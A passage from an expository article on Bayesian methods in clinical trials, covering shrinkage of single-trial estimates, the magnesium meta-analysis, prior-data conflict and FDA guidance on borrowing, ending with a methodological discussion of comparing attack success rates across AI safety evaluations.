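Their worked examples suggest as much. Five studies of toothpaste for sensitive teeth gave a standardised mean difference of 1.19, and the prior for oral health reduced it only to 1.08. The other example used two studies to examine whether honey, given to children for coughs, caused nervousness, insomnia or hyperactivity. Of the 75 children who received honey, 7 had such symptoms, while none of the 79 untreated children did. The published odds ratio was 9.4, with an interval from 1.2 to 76. Using the prior for respiratory infections and assuming some effect exists, Bartoš and colleagues estimated 4.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 18.

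### Why significant results are usually too large

When a treatment has only one trial, a prior can still come from trials of other treatments, which show how far trial results tend to be from the truth. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main results of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database and divided each estimate by its standard error. By convention, a result is statistically significant if this ratio, z = y/s, is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

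The z-value is the sum of the signal-to-noise ratio θ/s, which nobody can observe, and random error with a standard deviation of 1. Because that standard deviation is known, van Zwet and colleagues could subtract the error's contribution from the spread of the z-values and estimate the distribution of the signal-to-noise ratios. The median absolute ratio was 0.84.

A trial with that ratio has a power, or chance of reaching significance, of only 13%. Researchers usually plan for a power of 80% or 90%, but about 88% of the trials had a power below 80%. The planned figure assumes the benefit that researchers hope for, and most treatments provide less, so van Zwet and colleagues do not accuse the researchers of miscalculating.

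When power is low, significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect, which is often called the winner's curse. If θ/s is 0.84, an estimate in the right direction must be at least 2.3 times the true effect to be significant, and the significant estimates are on average 2.9 times the true effect. A reader does not know a trial's power, but van Zwet and colleagues put the typical exaggeration at a factor of 1.7 for a result that is only just significant. That factor is lower than 2.9 because more powerful trials produce a disproportionate share of the significant results.

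Selecting significant results can also make confidence intervals unreliable. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that when power is below 50%, the usual 95% intervals for significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. They also note that researchers often use a significant pilot study to decide how many patients a larger trial needs, and that the larger trial will be too small if the pilot exaggerated the effect.

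As a remedy, van Zwet and colleagues proposed in 2020 to replace the estimate with s times the average signal-to-noise ratio of trials with the same z-value. With their fitted distribution, this keeps about 56% of the estimate when z is 1, 63% when it is 1.96 and 80% when it is 4. When z is 8, it keeps 95%, because a small share of trials have very large signal-to-noise ratios. The rule uses only a ratio, so it gives the same answer in grams as in kilograms and doesn't require matching a prior to a scale. But it estimates only θ, the effect in the trial itself.

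### A meta-analysis of one trial

Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, extended this approach to μ. They argue that people commonly treat a trial's effect as a fixed property of the treatment, which amounts to assuming that τ is zero. People then use the ordinary confidence interval for θ as an interval for μ, but it is too narrow for that.

They again used the Cochrane database for their priors. They converted yes-or-no outcomes to a scale comparable with standardised mean differences and kept the 1,635 meta-analyses with at least five studies, which contain 18,368 trials. They then fitted one model in which each meta-analysis has its own μ and τ. The average effects follow a t distribution with scale 0.37 and about 5 degrees of freedom. The values of τ follow a lognormal distribution, where log τ has mean −1.82 and standard deviation 0.90.

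The median absolute value of μ is 0.28, and three quarters of the average effects are below 0.50, which makes them small by a common classification. The median of τ is 0.16, and half of its values lie between 0.09 and 0.30. Treatment effects therefore vary between studies by roughly half the size of the average effect. The median τ is little more than half the 0.29 in the table above, partly because van Zwet and colleagues kept the meta-analyses with little heterogeneity.

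Van Zwet and colleagues estimated the centre of the distribution for μ at −0.11. They fixed it at zero for the prior because the sign of an effect depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether researchers count the patients who died or those who survived.

Their example is a trial with an estimate y of 0.7 and a standard error s of 0.7. On this scale s is roughly 2/√n, so the trial would have only about eight patients. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 2.1.

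If the analyst uses the prior for τ but keeps a flat prior for μ, the estimate for θ stays at 0.7 with the same interval. The estimate for μ is also 0.7, but its interval widens to between −0.9 and 2.2. Röver and Friede show that, for a given τ, the variance of μ is s² + τ². The widening is slight here because the trial is so small. In a trial of 400 patients, s would be about 0.10, and a typical τ of 0.16 would nearly double the standard error for μ, to 0.19.

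Adding the prior for μ changes the result much more. The estimate for θ falls to 0.24 (interval −0.5 to 1.1) and the estimate for μ falls to 0.17 (interval −0.5 to 1.0). The estimate for μ is lower because some of the trial's apparent benefit may be due to its own patients and methods. A normal prior for θ with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 would give almost the same answer for θ, since the weight on the trial would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.49), or 34%. The probability that the treatment helped in this trial is 72%, and the probability that it helps on average in similar trials is 67%.

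The 2020 rule would shrink the same estimate only to about 0.39. It assumes that signal-to-noise ratios are unrelated to standard errors, which implies that smaller trials tend to study correspondingly larger effects. The newer method compares 0.7 with the effects that treatments usually have, and effects that large are uncommon.

Van Zwet and colleagues also use the method to resolve a paradox. A meta-analysis of several trials that disagree gives a wide interval for μ. If the analyst throws away all but one of them, the usual analysis of the remaining trial may well give a narrower interval, as if losing data had made the answer more certain. This happens because the estimand, the exact quantity being estimated, has changed from μ to θ. With a prior for τ, the analyst can still estimate μ from one trial, and the uncertainty grows as it should.

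They applied the method to all 18,368 trials one at a time and found that a single trial essentially never determines the sign of μ, however extreme its z-value, because even a huge trial estimates only its own θ. They consider this a strong argument for repeating studies.

### How well the method performs

Van Zwet and colleagues needed trials with known true effects to measure the method's errors, so they simulated a synthetic copy of the database. For each meta-analysis they drew a μ and a τ from the fitted distributions, this time with the centre at −0.11. They arranged the draws in the same order as the estimates from the real meta-analyses, so that μ and τ would be related much as they really are. For every trial they drew a θ and added random error scaled to the real trial's standard error. The resulting estimates and z-values had nearly the same distributions as the real ones.

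The table compares the Bayesian analysis with the usual one, which takes y ± 1.96s as the interval for both θ and μ. Root mean squared error is a typical distance between the estimate and the truth, with extra weight given to large misses. Bias is the average amount by which the estimate overstates the size of the effect, and coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value.

| Target and trials | Method | Root mean squared error | Bias in size | Coverage |
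|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ, all trials | Usual | 0.38 | 0.10 | 95% |
| θ, all trials | Bayesian | 0.29 | −0.06 | 95% |
| θ, significant trials | Usual | 0.42 | 0.21 | 90% |
| θ, significant trials | Bayesian | 0.29 | −0.01 | 95% |
| μ, all trials | Usual | 0.53 | 0.15 | 82% |
| μ, all trials | Bayesian | 0.35 | −0.11 | 93% |
| μ, significant trials | Usual | 0.72 | 0.41 | 63% |
| μ, significant trials | Bayesian | 0.38 | −0.03 | 94% |

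Across all trials, the usual interval has its stated coverage for θ, but it misses μ 18% of the time because it does not account for heterogeneity. Among significant trials, which are the ones people tend to hear about, the winner's curse adds to the error and the interval misses 37% of the time. The Bayesian intervals keep close to 95% coverage throughout.

For θ, van Zwet and colleagues calculate that the reduction in error is equivalent to having 71% more patients. For μ, they say it is equivalent to more than doubling the sample size. If sample size means the number of patients in the trial, this second comparison understates the benefit. Recruiting more patients reduces s but not τ, so the figures in the table imply that even a trial with unlimited patients would estimate μ with an error of about 0.37. The Bayesian estimate from a trial of ordinary size has an error of 0.35. A fairer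 comparison would be with running a second trial of the same treatment, which would halve the squared error.

The simulation favors the Bayesian method because the distributions that generated the true effects also supplied the prior. Van Zwet and colleagues therefore ran a check on the real data. They set aside one trial and pooled the others in its meta-analysis to get a separate estimate of μ. They then measured the squared distance from that separate estimate to the trial's own estimate, y, and to the Bayesian estimate from the same trial. The separate estimate also has errors, but because it comes from different trials, those errors add the same amount on average to both squared distances and cancel in their difference. Across the database, the squared distance was 0.19 smaller for the Bayesian estimate, compared with 0.16 smaller in the simulation.

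This is good evidence that the gain in accuracy is real, but the check did not test the coverage of the intervals and could not detect a bias common to all the trials in a meta-analysis.

### Truly large effects

The method does worse than the usual estimate when the true effect is large. With a normal prior of mean zero and standard deviation d, some algebra shows that the shrunken estimate has a smaller expected squared error than y only if

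θ² < s² + 2d².

For the trial with s = 0.7, taking d as 0.5, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error if the true effect is smaller than about 1.0 and increases it if the effect is larger. If the true effect is 0.2, the error falls from 0.49 to 0.07. If it is 1.2, the error rises from 0.49 to 0.69, and the average estimate is only 0.41. The 95% credible interval has 95% coverage only on average over the prior. It contains the true effect more than 99% of the time when that effect is 0.2, but only about half the time when it is 1.2.

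Shrinkage is still better on average because large effects are rare. Under this normal prior, fewer than 5% of true effects lie beyond the boundary when s is 0.7. The share approaches 16% in very large trials, but shrinkage barely changes their estimates.

Van Zwet and colleagues reply that the answer depends on how we group the simulated trials. If we group them by true effect, the usual estimate performs better among the largest effects, but if we group them by observed estimate, the Bayesian one performs better in every group and its bias is negligible. A reader of a trial report knows the estimate but not the true effect, so the second grouping is the relevant one. An estimate of 0.7 could come from a very effective treatment or from a modest one and some luck, and in the database the second explanation is much more common.

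That reply is convincing for someone who reads many trials and wants to be right as often as possible. It is less helpful to the developers of a truly exceptional treatment, because their first small trial will look unremarkable after shrinkage. They can overcome the prior by running a larger trial, which reduces s and therefore the weight on the prior.

### Is all of medicine the right comparison?

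The 72% probability of benefit is the share of trials with a positive true effect among trials picked at random from the Cochrane database that have an estimate of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.7. But someone reading a particular trial knows the disease, the drug and usually something about how the drug works, and this knowledge would often lead them to expect a larger or smaller effect than average. The trial is therefore not exchangeable with the rest of the database, because the reader would still know these things if the results were covered.

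Van Zwet and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2020 and expected it from both Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians. They answered that their method supplements other analyses and that a Bayesian might use it for calibration. The calculated probability of success is a lower bound if other evidence gives grounds for optimism, and an upper bound if it gives grounds for pessimism. This answer is sensible but concedes a lot, because a bound is less informative than the posterior probability the calculation appears to give. Readers must also judge whether the other evidence is favorable, which is a problem when they run the trial themselves, because such people are seldom pessimistic about it.

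The estimate for a lone trial depends on which earlier evidence it is compared with. The trial in the earlier worked example had an odds ratio of 0.55, which is a log odds ratio of −0.60, with a standard error of 0.30. In a rough calculation with the priors from Bartoš and colleagues, holding τ at the median of each prior, the estimate for θ becomes an odds ratio of 0.60 with the prior for all of medicine, 0.57 with the prior for oral health, and 0.70 with the prior for heart disease. A cardiologist who used the general prior would therefore shrink the result much less than past results in their own field warrant.

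The same calculation makes the objection a weaker reason to take the trial at face value. Using the unshrunken 0.55 assumes that effects of every size are equally common, which isn't true in any field of medicine. The broad prior is too broad for cardiology, but it is closer to the cardiology prior than a flat prior is.

A narrower comparison does not remove the difficulty altogether. Technology companies run many randomised experiments on their own products and can use the past results as a prior, which is a very close comparison. Yet Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that the estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all when the company has selected the experiments because they looked successful. They propose letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, so that less depends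 on one prior being right for all of them.

Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman estimated their priors from treatments with at least five trials each, since smaller meta-analyses contain little information about τ, but the method is meant for treatments with only one. Using a narrower field would not fix this mismatch. Researchers may have kept testing the treatments with five or more trials because early results were promising, or because they were contradictory, so μ and τ could both be different for treatments that never had a second trial.

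The priors also rest on the assumption that the published estimates are unbiased. If researchers tend to leave nonsignificant results unpublished, the database will make treatments look more effective than they are, and a prior based on it will shrink estimates too little. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) describes the Cochrane database as having some publication bias, but not much. An analysis that corrects for this bias uses only part of the data and typically gives much wider intervals.

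## What happens when the earlier evidence misleads?

Publication bias across a whole database makes a general prior built from it shrink estimates somewhat too little. The error can be much larger when an analyst builds a prior for one treatment from a few small trials, because those trials can agree and still be wrong. The standard example is magnesium for heart attacks.

### Magnesium after a heart attack

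In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers ran several small randomised trials of intravenous magnesium in patients who had just had a heart attack, and the results looked excellent. Egger and Davey Smith report in *Misleading meta-analysis* (1995) that an updated meta-analysis in 1993 led to claims that magnesium was "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" and that doctors should adopt it without delay. In 1995, ISIS-4, a trial with about 58,000 patients, found no benefit.

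*The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* gives the pooled odds ratio as the trials accumulated. Nearly all the patients added between the third and fourth rows were in ISIS-4.

| Trials | Patients | Common-effect odds ratio (95% interval) | Random-effects odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 415 | 0.40 (0.19 to 0.83) | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| 5 | 597 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.61) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.66) |
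| 10 | 3,685 | 0.64 (0.52 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.81) |
| 20 | 63,047 | 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08) | 0.65 (0.48 to 0.87) |
| 23 | 69,505 | 1.01 (0.96 to 1.07) | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92) |

Adding ISIS-4 hardly changed the random-effects estimate, because the model weights each study by 1/(s² + τ²) when it estimates μ. ISIS-4 had a standard error of about 0.03, so if τ is 0.5, its weight is about 4. A small trial with a standard error of 0.8 has a weight of 1.1. ISIS-4 therefore had less weight than four such trials combined, although it contained more than 90% of the patients.

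People disagreed about what these data meant. Eight reviewers gave their opinions for the same paper as the trials accumulated. After 20 trials, five agreed that magnesium had been shown to be beneficial and three disagreed. Li and colleagues later found an odds ratio of 0.99 with a common-effect model and 0.66 with a random-effects model, in a review that *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* reanalyses. They relied on the common-effect estimate and advised against magnesium.

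Higgins and Spiegelhalter (2002), in *Being sceptical about meta-analyses*, asked whether a Bayesian could have avoided the mistake. They found that a sceptical prior, which is centred on no effect and makes large benefits improbable, would have tempered the early enthusiasm, but only when combined with a random-effects model. The meta-analysis behind that enthusiasm had assumed a common effect.

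A rough calculation shows why a sceptical prior alone was not enough. Suppose a sceptic gives 95% probability to odds ratios between 0.75 and 1.33. Combining that prior with the common-effect result from the first ten trials gives an odds ratio of 0.75, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.88, which would have persuaded the sceptic. The prior has little influence here because a common-effect model treats the ten trials almost as if they were one large trial. If effects vary between trials, the same ten trials provide less information about μ, and the sceptical prior has more influence.

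Higgins and Spiegelhalter thought neither model was appropriate once ISIS-4 was included. They used the Bayesian framework to explore whether the effect depended on trial size or on patients' risk of dying without treatment, and warned that the answers could be sensitive to assumptions that looked innocuous.

### How small trials can agree on a wrong answer

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish favourable results than unfavourable ones. It distorts small trials most, because their estimates vary more by chance. Suppose a treatment has no effect and only trials whose estimates favour it are published. The average published log odds ratio is then −0.8 times the standard error. For trials with a standard error of 0.5, that is −0.40, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.67. For trials with the same standard error as ISIS-4, the corresponding odds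 ratio is 0.98.

The selection also makes the published trials look too consistent. In this example their estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.30, although chance alone should produce 0.50. A random-effects analysis will therefore usually estimate τ as zero. Twenty such trials would give a pooled estimate of −0.40 with a stated standard error of 0.11, and an analyst who turned this into a prior would have a distribution that was both biased and too narrow. (The same thing would happen if an AI developer published only its reassuring test results.)

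A funnel plot can reveal missing trials. It graphs each trial's estimate against its precision, so large trials should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If unfavourable small trials are missing, the plot is lopsided. When small trials show larger effects than large ones, statisticians call the pattern a small-study effect.

Publication bias is only one possible cause of the lopsided plot. Egger and Davey Smith note in *Misleading meta-analysis* that inadequate handling of data and analysis, which is also probably less common in large, well-monitored trials, could produce the same pattern. They could not tell how much each had contributed to the magnesium results, though they thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. They name two other treatments with a similar history: nitrates for heart attacks and aspirin for preventing pre-eclampsia,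 a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

The model's exchangeability assumption fails here for a reason the analyst could know in advance. The small trials were published partly because of their results, but ISIS-4 was going to be published whatever its result. Before seeing that result, an analyst who knew this would expect a smaller effect than the small trials had reported.

### Prior-data conflict

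ISIS-4 had enough data to outweigh any reasonable prior. Most trials are much smaller, so a confident but mistaken prior can dominate the combined estimate. Statisticians call it prior-data conflict when a new result would be very surprising if the prior were right.

If the prior for θ is normal with mean m and standard deviation d, the new estimate should fall around m with variance d² + s². The size of the conflict is therefore

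z = (y − m) / √(d² + s²).

Suppose earlier trials suggest a log odds ratio of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new trial gives 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15. The difference is 0.6 and its standard error is 0.18, so z is 3.3. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand trials.

The usual precision-weighted average does not account for this disagreement. It gives a posterior mean of −0.32, an odds ratio of 0.73, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.86. This is strong evidence of benefit, even though the new trial's result leaned slightly towards harm. The posterior standard deviation is 0.083, the same as if the trial had agreed perfectly with the prior, because its formula contains neither m nor y.

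Most conflicts are less obvious. Weber, Hemmings and Koch (2018), in *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, describe Bond and Opera, two trials of the drug omeprazole for indigestion. The same company ran both with almost identical protocols in different parts of the world. In Bond, 42.5% of patients on the higher dose became free of symptoms, compared with 26.0% on placebo. In Opera, the figures were 33.7% and 30.5%. The log odds ratios, 0.74 and 0.14, differ by only two standard errors.

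Suppose an analyst uses Bond as the prior for Opera. If τ is zero, the posterior log odds ratio for Opera is 0.44, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.73, so the analysis supports the drug even though Opera alone found almost no effect. If τ is 0.25, the estimate is 0.26 and the interval, from −0.10 to 0.63, includes zero. The conclusion therefore depends on τ, even though the two trials are very similar in design.

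### A prior that can give way

Schmidli and colleagues proposed a way to build doubt about the earlier evidence into the prior. Their robust MAP prior is a mixture of the informative prior from earlier trials and a vague prior that would apply if those trials turned out to be irrelevant. The analyst gives the informative part a weight w, which FDA describes as the probability that the earlier data apply.

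When the new estimate arrives, Bayes' theorem updates each part separately and also updates the weight:

new w = w·f₁(y) / [w·f₁(y) + (1 − w)·f₂(y)]

Here f₁(y) and f₂(y) are the probability densities of the estimate y under the informative part and the vague part. The part that predicted the result better gains weight.

Take the example above and put 80% of the weight on the informative prior, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The other 20% goes on a vague prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of an estimate of 0.1 is 0.0087 under the informative part and 0.39 under the vague part. The informative weight becomes

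0.8 × 0.0087 / (0.8 × 0.0087 + 0.2 × 0.39) ≈ 8%.

The posterior mean of θ would be −0.32 under the informative part of the prior alone and 0.10 under the vague part alone. Averaging them with weights of 8% and 92% gives a posterior mean of about 0.06. The probability that the treatment helps is 32%, compared with over 99.9% under the informative prior alone. The posterior standard deviation is 0.18, larger than the trial's own standard error, because the two parts give conflicting estimates and the analyst can't fully rule out either.

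The prior gives way only when the conflict is large:

| New estimate (s = 0.15) | Posterior mean, informative prior only | Weight left on the informative part | Posterior mean, robust prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.47 | 95% | −0.47 |
| −0.1 | −0.38 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.32 | 8% | 0.06 |

In the middle row, the informative part keeps two-thirds of the weight even though the new estimate is 0.4 away from its mean. A moderately biased prior can therefore do more harm than an absurd one, because an absurd prior is easy to detect.

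*Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) points out that the centre and width of the vague part are hard to justify scientifically. An analyst who widens the vague part to be cautious ends up trusting the earlier trials more, because a very wide prior spreads its probability over so many absurd values that it too predicts the new result badly. If the vague prior in the example had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the informative weight would be 47% and the posterior mean −0.09. With a standard deviation of 100, the informative weight would be 90%.

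A mixture prior protects small trials least. Suppose the new estimate is again 0.1 but its standard error is 0.5. This imprecise result is compatible with a true effect of −0.5, so the weight on the informative component rises slightly, from 80% to 82%, and the posterior mean is −0.37. Researchers mainly want to borrow from earlier evidence when their trials are small, which is also when it is hardest to detect a wrong prior. A mixture also doesn't help if the new trial shares the bias of the old ones, because their results then won't conflict.

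### How many patients is a prior worth?

By the 4/√n rule, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log odds scale has an effective sample size of (4/0.1)², or 1,600 patients. The new trial's standard error of 0.15 corresponds to about 710 patients. The prior therefore provides 69% of the total information, and anyone who compared the two sample sizes before the trial began would know that the trial probably could not change the conclusion. The vague part of the mixture is equivalent to only 16 patients.

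The calculation is even easier for a simple response rate. Analysts often describe uncertainty about a rate with a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of responders and non-responders. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, notes that analysts usually take the sum of the parameters as the effective sample size, so a beta distribution with parameters 12 and 28 carries as much information as data from 40 patients.

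Weber, Hemmings and Koch consider a drug that prevents rejection of transplanted kidneys. Three trials with 1,333 adults found that it worked about as well as the standard treatment, with a pooled log odds ratio for treatment failure of −0.035 and an interval from −0.28 to 0.21. A planned trial would enrol 106 children, half on each treatment. The drug would count as acceptable if the data ruled out a log odds ratio above 0.43 (an odds ratio of 1.54).

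Suppose treatment fails in 22 of the 53 children on the new drug and 16 of the 53 on the standard one. The children's log odds ratio is 0.50, worse than the limit. A rough calculation that assumes a common effect and uses the adult result as the prior gives a posterior mean of 0.01 and an interval whose upper end is 0.24, so the drug passes. It would still pass if treatment failed in 40 of the 53 children on the new drug. Weber, Hemmings and Koch warn that informative priors can determine the conclusion regardless of the new data.

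When the prior is a mixture, the amount of borrowing depends on the trial's result, so there is no single effective sample size to report before the trial. The FDA advises calculating it across the plausible range of outcomes, reporting the maximum and the mean, and recalculating it once the data are in.

### The dispute over error rates

Regulators traditionally judge a trial design by its power and its type I error (false-positive) rate, the chance that the trial declares success when the treatment does not work. Researchers often justify borrowing by saying it increases power.

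*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, *Biometrical Journal*, 2019) proves that, in most standard designs, using external information cannot increase power if the false-positive rate must stay below its usual limit. Its example is a trial of a cancer drug in 40 children. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded to the drug. A response rate of only 20% in children would make the drug uninteresting, so the trial succeeds if the posterior probability that their response rate exceeds 20% is at least 95%. The table adds the resulting error rates and the power if the true response rate is 30%.

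| Prior | Responders needed out of 40 | False-positive rate | Power if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior with a fixed weight of one half | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Robust mixture with equal weights | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Random-effects model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Power prior with its weight estimated from the data | 11 | 16% | 69% |

All the borrowing methods raise power by reducing the number of responders needed for a positive result. To restore the original false-positive rate, an analyst must require a posterior probability of 97% to 99% instead of 95%. This raises the number of responders needed back to 13 and eliminates the gain in power.

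The adult result is fixed before the children's trial starts, so any borrowing rule, however elaborate, amounts to a list of the children's results that count as success. For trials of this kind, the list with the most power for a given false-positive rate is known to be all results at or above some minimum. A borrowing rule can at best match that list's power. For this reason, *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) recommends comparing a borrowing design with a non-borrowing one that has the same false-positive rate. In the example, a trial that ignored the adults and counted 12 or more responders as success would also have a power of 56%.

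The argument depends on the external data being fixed. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that it only partly applies to basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once, because their results all arrive together and no single test is best against every possible pattern of effects. Borrowing can therefore increase power somewhat in these trials, although most borrowing methods still do not control the false-positive rate.

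Defenders of borrowing accept the proof but dispute whether the false-positive rate is the right thing to control. That rate is the chance of declaring success when the treatment is useless, and the earlier evidence may make it unlikely that the treatment is useless. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) distinguishes this rate from the Bayesian one, which is the share of mistakes among trials declared successful.

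Using adult data to lower the bar for success can raise the false-positive rate yet reduce the share of successful trials that are false positives. Suppose the children's true response rate is either 20% or 30%, and that both were equally probable before the adult trial. Without the adult data and with a bar of 13 responders, 9% of successful trials would be false positives. If children respond like adults, the adult result raises the probability of the 30% rate to 76%. Lowering the bar to 11 responders then almost quadruples the false-positive rate, but only 7% of successful trials would be false positives. If the adult result is irrelevant to children, lowering the bar raises that share from 9% to 19%.

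The main disagreement is therefore about how relevant the earlier evidence is, and Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth largely share this view. They do not want to discourage borrowing, but they conclude that anyone who uses external data must give up strict control of the false-positive rate, and that the important question is whether the prior information can be trusted.

In a November 2026 blog post, *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, Viele compares the choice to selecting an operation for patients of two types that surgeons cannot tell apart. One operation kills 2.5% of patients of either type. The other kills 1.0% of the first type and 2.6% of the second. A rule that caps the death rate for each type at 2.5% forbids the second operation, although most people would prefer it unless they thought nearly all patients were of the second type. Viele accepts that regulators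 should limit false positives, but argues that borrowing data for the control group can be the better way to do so if the aim is fewer false conclusions overall.

Some investigators have openly accepted a higher risk of false positives in exchange for more power. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis trials, describes a planned analysis of the TIGRIS trial using a prior based on an earlier trial, EUPHRATES. It acknowledges that the chance of declaring a benefit when the treatment has none will exceed 5%, and that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power.

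Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, propose a compromise in which the extra false positives a trial may allow depend on the observed conflict between the prior and the data. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"*, reply that such calculations fix both the true value and the external data, as if the two were unrelated, although under the model they should be close together. In the example they discuss, the external and current control groups should rarely differ by more than 0.77, but the error calculations include cases where the external result would be very improbable under the model. They think an analyst who worries about such cases should change the model, for instance by adding a heterogeneity parameter or a mixture,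 rather than the decision threshold.

Friede and Röver also cite the guarantee that Bayesian intervals are correct on average over the prior, but this holds only if true effects arise as the prior describes. A prior built from the early magnesium trials would have made a true effect near zero almost impossible, so the error rate averaged over that prior would have looked excellent. The ordinary false-positive rate is a crude measure, but it would have shown how often the analysis would find a benefit if magnesium had none, which turned out to be the case that mattered. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for both the average error rate and the false-positive rate.

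Another difficulty with average error rates is deciding whose prior to average over. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) reports simulations of trials in which investigators analyse the data repeatedly as they accumulate. It finds that Bayesian error measures are meaningful alternatives to the traditional ones, but they change when the people involved hold different priors, and the change grows with each additional analysis.

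### What FDA asks of an informative prior

FDA published its draft guidance on 12 January 2026 and invited comments until 13 March. Friede and Röver still cited it as a draft in October 2026, so FDA had apparently not finalised it by then. The guidance is not binding, even on FDA, but it describes what a company should expect to justify.

FDA does not require every Bayesian trial to keep its false-positive rate to the usual one-sided 2.5%. It considers that limit suitable when the prior contains no outside information. When a company borrows external data, FDA may agree to judge the trial by the posterior probability that the treatment works, provided that the prior reflects those data accurately and comprehensively. FDA has accepted borrowing before, for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that it approved in 2022. The main analysis of Rebyota's final-stage trial incorporated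 data from an earlier trial of the same product.

In return, FDA wants a strong justification for borrowing, including why a trial without borrowing would be impractical. The company should decide how it will search for and select evidence before it starts, and describe the sources it excluded as well as those it used. It should include evidence that gives grounds for scepticism and explain how it avoided choosing the most favourable studies. FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before anyone involved has seen the results to be borrowed.

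The company must also judge how relevant the earlier data are, given their age, changes in ordinary care, and differences in patients, outcomes and measurement. FDA generally prefers randomised comparisons and individual patient records, which let analysts adjust for differences between trials. It will often expect the company to discount the earlier data to some degree. Without discounting, FDA notes, evidence from adults could meet the usual criteria for success before any child had enrolled.

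Before the trial, the company should simulate how the design performs under plausible degrees of prior-data conflict, including the case where the treatment has no effect. Afterwards, it should report how far the data conflicted with the prior and repeat the analysis with different amounts of borrowing. Software is beginning to support these steps. *bayprior* (2026) describes a package that combines conflict checks, sensitivity analyses and robust priors with reports meant for regulators.

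FDA advises against using the rise in the false-positive rate to measure a prior's influence, partly because dynamic methods borrow less when the results are close to no effect. But in the example of the 40 children, these methods still borrowed enough to double or quadruple the false-positive rate, because the adult response rate of 30% was close to the uninteresting rate of 20%. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth chose those numbers to make the problem visible, but a modest effect in adults is not unusual.

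The rules against selective use of evidence also apply to the company's own choices. They work well when the company borrows from its own trials, since it knows about all of them, but they cannot correct for a trial that someone else ran and never published. The sceptical priors that FDA discusses elsewhere in the guidance are more useful in that case. FDA suggests them where related drugs have repeatedly failed, or where a new drug is unlikely to offer more than a small improvement, though it says they have not been standard practice in drug development.

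*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, a paper from September 2026, advises researchers to show a reference analysis without the prior. The FDA also says that adding an analysis with a noninformative or minimally informative prior is often helpful. In the worked example, readers would see an odds ratio of 0.73 (0.62 to 0.86) with the informative prior and 1.11 (0.82 to 1.48) from the new trial alone, so they could tell that the benefit came entirely from the earlier trials. They would still have to decide which estimate to believe, because the reference analysis is a useful check on the prior but isn't neutral, as it is open to the winner's curse.

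## Do safety evaluations from different labs measure the same quantity?

The random-effects model allows true effects to differ between studies, but it assumes that every study estimates the same kind of effect. In the magnesium trials, each θ was an odds ratio for death. Averaging odds ratios for death with changes in blood pressure would give a meaningless number, however good the estimate of τ. An analyst therefore has to check that studies share an estimand before pooling them.

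Safety evaluations often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that the tested system complied. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two such rates are comparable, and begin with an example from clinical trials. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three. Nobody would accept the difference as evidence for the new treatment, even if it were statistically significant. They find that published work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, often compares rates that similarly measure different things.

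They set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands must be comparable. To state an estimand, a tester has to define what counts as an undesirable output, which population of harmful goals the result should represent, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of attempts. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rate must measure that estimand accurately. The goals in the test have to represent the intended population, and the judge's decisions have to match the definition of an undesirable output. Both conditions also apply to averaging several rates.

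The requests in a safety test may not represent the population they are meant to sample. One large study used 160 requests that supposedly violated AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. The original study wrongly counted answers to those last two requests as failures.

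### One attempt or the best of many

Despite its name, an attack success rate is usually a share of goals, and labs differ in how many attempts they allow at each goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and the lab counts a goal as achieved when any of K attempts succeeds, the probability of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

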